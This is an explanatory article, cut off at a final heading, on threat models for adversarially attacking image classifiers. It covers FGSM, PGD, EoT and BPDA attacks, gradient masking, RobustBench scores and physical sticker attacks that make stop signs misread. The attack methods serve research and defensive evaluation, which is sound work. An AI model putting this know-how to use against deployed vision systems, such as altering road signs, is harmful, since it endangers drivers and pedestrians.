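# Threat models in adversarial robustness evaluation: perturbations optimised by attackers and by a model's owner

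## What a threat model specifies, and who perturbs the input

An image classifier takes a picture, as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "warplane". Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make an accurate classifier return the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the study of such changes and of classifiers that withstand them. Researchers usually report the percentage of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. That percentage depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A threat model is the written statement of those assumptions.

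In most of this work, only the attacker modifies the image. But the classifier's owner can use the same technique to look for a small perturbation that makes the correct label harder for an attacker to change. Each party has its own aims, knowledge and limits, but the usual threat model describes only the attacker's.

Attackers and model owners both rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write a classifier as a function f(θ, x), where x lists the pixel values and θ lists the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps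 while the images stay fixed. The direction of each step comes from back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers of the network. Continuing back-propagation one step further, to the input, gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Someone who perturbs an input uses these numbers to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

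### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as making a classifier label a cat as a dog. Some errors may not matter. Carlini and colleagues note that the designer of a malware detector may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but hardly at all about harmless programs that raise an alarm.

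Capabilities are what the attacker may change, and by how much. For images, the usual rule limits the change to any single pixel to a budget, ε. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8, and all pixels may change at once. This is a limit in the maximum norm, or ℓ∞. Other rules limit the number of pixels changed (ℓ0) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (ℓ2).

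A pixel budget is often an unrealistic limit on an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. This attacker can crop the video, add a border or film a television screen. The viewers can see that the picture has changed, but they don't mind because they are on the attacker's side. The attacker has to preserve the content of the match, but has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defences against small perturbations address no specific security problem. Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel budget is "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but argue that it is exact enough to compute with and that a classifier that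 fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. A good score under a pixel budget, however, may mean little against attackers who can exceed it.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the top label. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, count any preprocessing of the image as part of the system the attacker may or may not know. This matters a good deal when the owner's preprocessing includes its own optimisation.

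These labels are coarse. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a review of attacks on image classifiers, sorts what an attacker can know into four categories: information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. The review found that these transfer attacks work nearly as well as attacks with direct knowledge of the model when the attacker knows enough about the training data or process. A threat model that only rules out access to the weights can therefore still allow strong attacks.

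Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume by default that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. The rule comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a small key secret. A defence may also have a secret, but the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but an attacker can extract a single fixed random vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

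Carlini and colleagues give a reason for specifying a threat model that has little to do with security. A scientific claim needs some experiment that could contradict it, and they argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. If the claim "this classifier is robust" puts no limit on the attacker, anyone can refute it by replacing an image of a cat with one of a dog, or by flipping bits in the stored weights. If there is a limit but only the designer knows it, no attack can refute the claim, because the designer can answer every success by calling the change too large or the attacker too well informed. A single sufficiently good attack can refute a claim that states its limits, such as "60% of these test images keep their correct label against an attacker who has the weights and moves each pixel by at most 8/255".

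A threat model also constrains attackers. If a designer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 1.5, a critic who finds damaging changes under some other measure has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim. Threat models are useful even when there is no real attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a search for the worst case within stated limits might find it.

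### One optimisation problem with two signs

With a budget in place, the attacker's task is a maximisation. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, put it next to its mirror image, the task of a designer who wants the classifier to succeed:

```
attacker:  choose δ to maximise  L(θ, x + δ, y)   with every |δ_i| ≤ ε
owner:     choose δ to minimise  L(θ, x + δ, y)   with every |δ_i| ≤ ε
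```

Here δ is the perturbation added to the picture x. The attacker and the model's owner can use the same loss, weights and set of permitted changes, but their budgets often differ.

The attack on the first line that takes the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. In the paper's best-known demonstration, moving each pixel of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave it. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum of n pixels with weights of average size m,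 then n changes of size ε, each with the right sign, shift the sum by εmn. Because n is in the thousands or more, the total shift can be large even when the change to each pixel is tiny.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the idea in smaller steps. After each step it projects the picture back into the budget, which for a pixel limit means clipping any pixel that has strayed too far from its starting value. Write g for the gradient of the loss for the correct label at the current picture, and α for the step size:

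```
attacker:  x ← project( x + α · sign(g) )
owner:     x ← project( x − α · sign(g) )
```

An untargeted attack and an owner's protective perturbation differ only in the sign of the gradient step, so a programmer can turn the attack into a protective tool by editing one character. A targeted attacker also lowers a loss, as the targeted form of FGSM in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows, but it is the loss for the wrong label they want, not for the correct label the owner uses.

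To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Their version of adversarial training, which fits the weights to images perturbed by PGD, relies on that conjecture. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot exclude isolated points with a much higher loss. FGSM lacks such evidence, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only attack in an evaluation, because its inventors meant it as a demonstration and many weak defences stop it.

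Clean accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly without any attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Every robust accuracy figure therefore depends on how close that attack came to finding the worst case. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that an imperfect attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A better attack can lower the figure but not raise it.

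Plain PGD also assumes that the classifier receives exactly the pixels that the optimiser produced. A camera breaks that assumption with every change of angle or light. Expectation over transformation, or EoT, deals with this by optimising the average result over many random views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, choose a distribution T of transformations t (rotations, shifts, lighting, even the rendering of a 3D object from a random viewpoint) and then solve

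```
maximise over x′:  average over t from T of  log P( target label | t(x′) )
```

with a penalty on how different t(x′) looks from t(x), again on average. At each step the optimiser samples transformations, computes the gradient through them, and moves x′. Athalye and colleagues used this to design a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle, with "rifle" as a randomly chosen target. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints the classifier returned "rifle" for 82, some other wrong label for 16 and a turtle label for 2. A printed baseball with the target "espresso" did less well, at 59, 31 and 10. The wider the range of views, the larger the perturbation had to be.

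Attackers can also use EoT against a defence that adds random noise or random steps. They treat the randomness as one more set of transformations, run the defence several times and average the gradients. This can be part of an adaptive attack, an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because an evaluator can have every weight and still run a standard attack that is unsuited to the defence. For example, the attack may fail because one of the defence's steps has no useful gradient. The usual remedy is BPDA, which replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility", and they ask designers to try to break their own defence before claiming anything for it.

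### A worked example with three coordinates

A classifier with three inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Its score is 2a − b + c − 0.7, and a positive score means it predicts the correct label. At the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.4, so the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), the standard loss for a two-class model, which falls as the score rises. At this input the loss is 0.51.

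The score rises by 2 for each unit increase in a, falls by 1 for each unit increase in b, and rises by 1 for each unit increase in c. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 per coordinate therefore lowers a, raises b and lowers c, which changes the input to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15). The score drops by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.6 to −0.2, so the classifier is now wrong, and the loss rises to 0.80. With no attacker present, an owner with a budget of 0.1 per coordinate raises a, lowers b and raises c, which changes the original input to (0.6, 0.1, 0.4). The score rises by 0.4 to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.37.

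Because the score is a weighted sum, the single FGSM step gives the best possible perturbation here, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for models of this type. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches the same point more slowly. The score goes from 0.4 to 0.2, 0 and then −0.2, after which the projection undoes each further step. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, which is why the additional steps are worth the extra computation.

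Random changes are much less effective. Of the eight ways to move all three coordinates up or down by exactly 0.15, only one makes the score negative. With thousands of coordinates, a random guess has practically no chance of getting every sign right, while a single gradient calculation gives them all. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on full images, using a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

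### What to state once the owner also perturbs

If both parties perturb the same input, the attacker with a budget of 0.15 and the owner with a budget of 0.1, the result depends on details that a threat model written for only one of them does not cover.

| Order of moves and assumption | Final score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Owner first; attacker's budget runs from the owner's version | 0.2 | correct |
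| Owner first; attacker's budget runs from the original | −0.2 | wrong |
| Attacker first; owner knows the true label | 0.2 | correct |
| Attacker first; owner trusts the classifier's own label | −0.6 | wrong |

The model owner trains or deploys the classifier and controls its pipeline. A user supplies images to the classifier or relies on its answers, and usually has no control over the weights. The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer. Either the owner or a user can be the defender. An owner who controls the landing pad that a drone must find can repaint the pad as a defence. A user who uploads a photograph may want to protect it on its way to a classifier that somebody else runs, which is close to the setting of *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2021), where the adversary intercepts images in transit.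 A defender who isn't the owner needs the weights, or a decent substitute for them, to compute gradients, so a threat model has to specify who the defender is and what access they have.

A threat model should begin by stating who moves first, which can mean either who settles on a method first or who alters a particular image first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method first, since a fixed attack procedure produces a fixed distribution of images and the defender can train on samples from it. The lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) makes the same point, and adds that the white-box setting implies a defender who moves first and that many papers leave this unstated. A preemptive defender alters the image before the attacker does, and a test-time defender alters it afterwards. The test-time defender does not gain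 the advantage Gilmer and colleagues describe by altering the image last, because this defender has still settled on a method first. An attacker who has the code can run the defender's step inside their own search and choose an image that survives it.

The owner's minimisation also requires the true label y, which someone who designs an object or protects a known photograph can supply. After an attack, the owner has only the classifier's prediction, which the attacker may have changed. In the example, an owner who trusts a score of −0.2 pushes it down to −0.6 and makes the error more confident. This rule can never correct an error, because it makes positive scores more positive and negative scores more negative, so the predicted label never changes. Croce and colleagues describe test-time defences that instead optimise an auxiliary loss, which can be computed without the label, in the hope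 that lowering it also undoes the attack. Whether it does has to be tested empirically.

A threat model that calls the attacker "white-box" also needs to specify what the attacker knows when the defence involves more than one network. Croce and colleagues give their attacker the weights of the classifier and any auxiliary network, and the knowledge that an optimisation runs at test time, but not the state of the random number generator. For defences that process images in batches, they consider both an attacker who controls one image in the batch and one who controls all of them. For a preemptive defence, the threat model should also specify whether the attacker can obtain the unprotected original.

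What the attacker's budget allows depends on whether it is measured from the original input or from the owner's version. In the first line of the table, the attacker starts from the owner's version, (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), and can lower the score only to 0.2. In the second, the attacker may choose any input within 0.15 of the original, and so can move to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15) as if the owner had done nothing. That point is 0.25 per coordinate from the owner's version. Neither convention is wrong, but if the budget represents what a person would notice, it matters which picture that person has for comparison. A paper that doesn't state its convention can report protection that comes entirely from the choice of centre.

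The limit on the owner's perturbation also needs a justification, because an unlimited protective perturbation is as uninformative as an unlimited attack. Salman and colleagues remark that a designer with precise control over every pixel could write the correct label into the picture.

Last, the amount of computation depends on who optimises the perturbation. A designer optimises an object once, but a test-time defender does extra computation on every input, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. Across the nine defences that Croce and colleagues timed, classification took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying classifier alone. Attacking such a defence also takes more computation, since each step of an adaptive attack may involve running the whole defence, several times over if it is random. Carlini and colleagues advise against counting this as protection,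 at least when the difference is modest, because few realistic attackers can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. If a defence holds only because attacking it is slow, the threat model should state how much computing power the attacker has.

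## Benchmark attacks on CIFAR-10 within a fixed pixel budget

The most studied threat model for image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 10,000 test images. The attacker knows the whole classifier, including its weights, and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. The model's owner also perturbs images, but only during training, before the attacker gets the final weights.

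Using the same dataset and pixel budget lets two laboratories compare their results. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker chooses 3,072 numbers, each from a band 16/255 wide. The rules forbid nearly everything else an attacker might do, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colours or covering a corner of it. All errors count as equally bad. The rules also don't establish whether any real attacker would keep to such a budget, which is easier to judge in a concrete case such as altered road signs. The benchmark assumes that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard for this threat model, says that researchers choose the usual budgets with this assumption in mind. Experiments with people have since cast some doubt on the assumption.

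### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the owner attacks its own training images and fits the weights to the results. In the notation of the previous section, the owner solves

```
choose θ to minimise:  average over (x, y) of  [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]   with every |δ_i| ≤ 8/255
```

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is ordinary training. In practice the owner alternates between them. It runs PGD on a batch of labelled images against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats both steps on the next batch with the new weights. The owner has the true labels at this stage, so it avoids the problem of a defender who has only the classifier's own prediction.

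Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical PGD recipe. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes ten steps of 2/255. A pixel needs only eight such steps to cross its permitted band, so ten are enough to reach either end from any starting point. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with this attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their loss function has a setting that balances accuracy on perturbed images against accuracy on ordinary ones.

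Ten steps of PGD only approximate the inner maximum in the training objective. If the attack used in training is weak, training can lower the loss by finding weights on which that attack fails, but a stronger attack may still succeed.

Adversarial training still improves robust accuracy substantially. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The oldest well-known adversarially trained network, by Mądry and colleagues, has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

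### Hidden gradients

Many other defences once had better results than this, but later evaluations lowered them. PGD can fail because the gradient it follows is useless, even when the classifier is as easy to fool as it was without the defence.

The three-coordinate classifier from the previous section had a score of 0.4 at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and an attacker with a budget of 0.15 could lower it to −0.2. Suppose the owner multiplies the score by 1,000. Every label stays the same because only the sign of the score matters, so the attacker's input still causes an error. But the loss at the starting point is now log(1 + e^−400), and its gradient is around 10^−170, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM moves the input according to the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the input unchanged, as does PGD if it starts from the original input. An evaluator who ran only those attacks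 would count the input as safe.

If the owner rounds each coordinate to, say, the nearest 0.05 before computing the score, the effect is similar. A rounding function is flat between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Back-propagation multiplies by that zero and returns a gradient of zero.

To avoid this problem, BPDA runs the real classifier, rounding included, in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. This is a fair approximation because rounding returns something close to its input. The gradient of the score is then (2, −1, 1) again, and one step leads to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15). Rounding doesn't change that point, and the score is −0.2. For an operation that changes its input more drastically, the attacker needs another smooth function that approximates it.

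Some defences spoil the gradient with randomness instead, and against those, attackers use EoT.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They distinguished gradients shattered by a non-differentiable step, gradients made noisy by randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode in a long computation. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference that year relied on such effects, and they broke six completely and one partly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the kinds of defence that fell to such attacks, including JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, and networks that try to remove noise from the image.

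Once the remedy was public, designers began to test their defences with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They chose instructive cases, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But it does show that knowing about BPDA and EoT was not enough, because an evaluator still had to work out which part of a given defence was stopping the attack.

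The k-Winners-Take-All defence illustrates the size of the errors. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the input can abruptly change which values survive. According to Croce and colleagues in the RobustBench paper, its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. A standard set of attacks reduced that to 18.50%, and thirty restarts of an attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 7.40%.

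### AutoAttack and the upper bound

That standard set is AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the person who runs it. It applies four attacks in sequence, each only to the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the correct class's score and the best rival's, and divides it by another gap between scores. If the owner multiplies every score by 1,000, the factor cancels.
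3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search. It needs no gradient, so an owner cannot stop it merely by hiding one.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. The benchmark's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, shows why this matters, using 50 images and an adversarially trained network that labels 46 of them correctly. Plain PGD leaves 29 correct (58%). The first attack in AutoAttack leaves 27, and the second reduces that to 26 (52%). The network is the same throughout, so the lower accuracy comes only from a better search for perturbations.

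A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of images for which no permitted perturbation changes the label. A successful attack proves that an image doesn't belong in that share, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it does, because the search may have missed a damaging perturbation. Calculating the true figure exactly is impractical for networks of any size. The RobustBench paper notes that the calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no known method does it efficiently.

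Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving for some images that no permitted perturbation can succeed. For most networks this bound is far below the accuracy measured under attack, but one RobustBench entry has 32.24% of images proven robust and 32.64% surviving AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, whereas no range this narrow is known for the leading entries. The tradeoff is that it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

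### RobustBench's rules and its scores

AutoAttack is reliable only for defences that don't obstruct it, so the leaderboard has three rules. An entry must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, which excludes defences that round the picture. Its output must be deterministic, and it must not run an optimisation when it classifies a picture. The maintainers would rather leave out some good defences than list inflated numbers, and they acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. The third rule excludes every defence in which the owner computes a new perturbation at inference, so those need separate evaluations. The remaining entries are static models, whose owners don't change the inputs or weights after training.

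Designers must also publish a paper and provide the weights, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. If Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software prints a warning. Something is probably wrong with the gradients in that case, because Square Attack has less information than the gradient attacks and should not do better. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has reached with any attack.

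These are some of the entries as of April 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same, with MeanSparse added | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| The same, with MeanSparse added | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
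| The same, with a neural ODE block added | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best score is therefore 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that model first. The top score in 2021 was 66.56%, so the record rose by about seven points by 2024 and has not changed since.

All three add-ons in the table seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but scored below the underlying network once evaluators used other attacks. MeanSparse adds operators to a finished, adversarially trained network. They suppress small variations of the internal features around their average, on the theory that the attacker depends on these variations more than the classifier does. Under AutoAttack, this seemed to gain 1.57 points over the best model. But suppressing small variations also flattens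 the function, much as rounding does, and when evaluators ran APGD with BPDA, the gain became a loss of 0.61 points. The neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, did worse. Evaluators optimised perturbations on the underlying network and transferred them to the modified one, which reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the underlying network. MeanSparse shows the same pattern in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where it falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the unmodified network's 42.66%.

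Some of these losses are small enough that a better attack on the unmodified networks could reverse the order. The apparent gains are harder to defend, but they are still being reported. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the same entries by AutoAttack alone and lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%.

Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness. Across the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at this budget, mean clean accuracy is 87.49% and mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.50% on clean images. Part of that 12-point gap in clean accuracy comes from older or smaller networks. The mean gap shrinks to 7.59 points when the defended models are compared with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design. The leading models lose less than the average, and the top one is a little under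 six points below the best undefended classifier. An owner who expects few attacks might reasonably choose an undefended model to avoid even that loss.

More computing power alone won't close the remaining gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many smaller training runs and used them to plan their record model, which took 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The curves flatten out near 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs, and a better training method could change the curve.

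The 90% figure also reflects a problem with the benchmark itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues had people label the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that the original label no longer fits what a person sees in about 10% of attacked images. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse. A classifier that agreed with people would be marked wrong on such images, so a perfect score would be undesirable even if it were possible. The budget of 8/255 is therefore a little too large for pictures this small, at least when the target is a robust network.

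### Whether evaluations have improved

For static models that follow the rules, the reported accuracies now look fairly trustworthy. Among the top fifteen leaderboard entries, excluding two that use MeanSparse and one that mixes two networks, accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under the best known attack differ by at most 0.06 points. A difference of zero is weak evidence, because for many entries nobody may have tried very hard to beat AutoAttack. However, some designers ran additional attacks on their own models and lowered accuracy by only hundredths of a point.

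Outside those rules, bad evaluations still get through peer review. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, discusses a paper due to appear at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. The paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini calls this mathematically impossible. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every pixel of every picture the same middle grey. The classifier then has to give all the digits the same label, so it can be right about only one in ten. A reviewer could have refuted the claim without running an attack, by comparing the budget with the pixel scale.

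Smaller shortcuts are common and do less damage. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and omits FAB as too weak to matter. It reports that its accuracies come out about half a point above the leaderboard's. Some papers claim advances of about that size, so such figures are comparable only with others from the same procedure.

Evaluators take shortcuts partly because thorough attacks require a lot of computation, which recent work tries to reduce. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, propose an attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to another loss. They report that it is almost as effective as the version that aims at specific wrong classes, which needs more computation. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of the checks that evaluators used to do by hand. It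 compares white-box with black-box results to catch hidden gradients before the main attacks run, and it tests each model under several kinds of budget.

AI agents could in principle take over the slow part, working out why an attack fails on a particular defence. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had language-model agents attack published image defences using their released code. The agents did much better on tidy versions written as exercises than on the real code. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and agents have improved so much since that the result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

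### Attackers who don't keep to the assumed budget

Robustness to an attacker who respects the 8/255 limit may not carry over to other attackers, partly because they can make different changes. The leaderboard's second threat model for CIFAR-10 limits the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between the original and altered pictures to 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74, which exceeds this limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within it but breaks the 8/255 limit. Each threat model therefore permits changes that the other forbids, so training against one leaves parts of the other untested.

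The evidence is mixed on how far robustness under one threat model carries over to others. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 defences and found that two defences could change places in the ranking as the budget grew or the attack took more steps, so the more robust defence at one budget may be the less robust at another. They also found that adversarially trained models remained the most robust, including under threats they hadn't trained for. But according to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, an undefended network labels 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three networks with pixel-budget training label between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. According to the same README, adversarial training does help on average over all the kinds of natural corruption in that test set.

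Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal treat the mismatch formally in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). The owner trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker who turns up uses a larger target threat model T. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns the picture into a list of internal features, and a final layer that reads a label off those features. Leaving aside the error from having only a finite sample of images, their result has this form:

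```
loss under T  ≤  loss under S  +  ρ · V(h, T)

V(h, T) = average over x of the largest distance ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖,
          where x₁ and x₂ are any two pictures that T allows for x
```

Here ρ is the most the loss can rise per unit of movement in the features. Both threat models permit the unaltered picture, so its loss is at most the worst loss under S. Moving from that picture to the worst one under T shifts the features by at most the distance in V, so the loss rises by at most ρ times that distance. If the features barely move under T, robustness to S carries over to T.

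A large V doesn't prove that the defence will fail under T, since the features may move in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. An owner who cannot foresee T also cannot calculate V for it. The owner can still measure how much the features vary under S and penalise that variation during training, in the hope that variation under T falls too. Dai and colleagues found in experiments that this often improved accuracy under attacks not included in training, though the inequality alone does not guarantee it.

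Defenders of the benchmark mostly accept the objection. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that a good score doesn't make a model safe to deploy. Defenders support the narrow target because people can check it, as evaluators did when they took away MeanSparse's lead. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues give a related reason for caution about moving on too fast. They note that progress has been slow even on small image perturbations, where everyone agrees on what counts as a successful attack. Research on attacks against language models has no such agreement, so they expect progress there to be harder to measure.

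This is a good argument for keeping the benchmark, and the rise from 44% to 74% is real progress against one well-defined attacker. But an owner who expects rotated pictures, stickers or fog has to measure robustness to those separately.

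## Altered road signs and commercial traffic-sign recognition

An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can only change the sign or put something else near the road, and cannot edit the pixels that reach the car's classifier. The attacker also doesn't control the distance, angle or lighting at which the camera records the result. If the target is a car on sale, the attacker usually lacks the classifier's weights too, and a wrong label passes through several more processing steps before it can affect what the car does.

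### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known attack of this kind, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier labelled it as a speed limit of 45. They had the classifier's weights, but they changed only the surface of the sign because the background varies as a car approaches. A camera may not register very faint changes, so they used visible stickers that looked like graffiti, which drivers ignore.

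To find the pattern, they solved

```
minimise over δ:   λ · ‖M · δ‖  +  NPS(δ)  +  average over x of  L(θ, x + T(M · δ), y*)
```

Here y* is the label the attacker wants, and M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The average, a form of EoT, runs over real photographs of the sign from many positions and in different light, plus artificially cropped and brightened versions. T turns and scales the stickers to fit the sign in each picture. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours the printer can't produce. For each colour in the design, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so a printable colour adds nothing to the score.

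The researchers chose where to put the mask by first optimising over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then put the stickers where the changes were concentrated.

The researchers tested the stickers on a classifier they had trained, which distinguished 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. It returned "Speed Limit 45" for photographs of the altered stop sign from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Some results were close, such as the one at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. The researchers then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a similar design succeeded in 80% of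 the still photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

For these results, the researchers cropped every picture around the sign by hand. When they cropped partly at random, the first classifier gave the intended wrong label in 70% of cases on average and the second in 60%. The first gave some wrong label, intended or not, in 90% of cases and the second in 100%, and any wrong label is enough for an attacker who only wants cars to miss the stop sign.

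A car's camera images aren't cropped to the sign in advance, so the car needs a detector, a network that finds objects in a whole frame and labels them. A reply from the same year, written after Eykholt's team had shared its data, states its conclusion in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). In the final version of their own paper, Eykholt and colleagues mentioned an improved algorithm that did fool a detector.

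### From research classifiers to cars on sale

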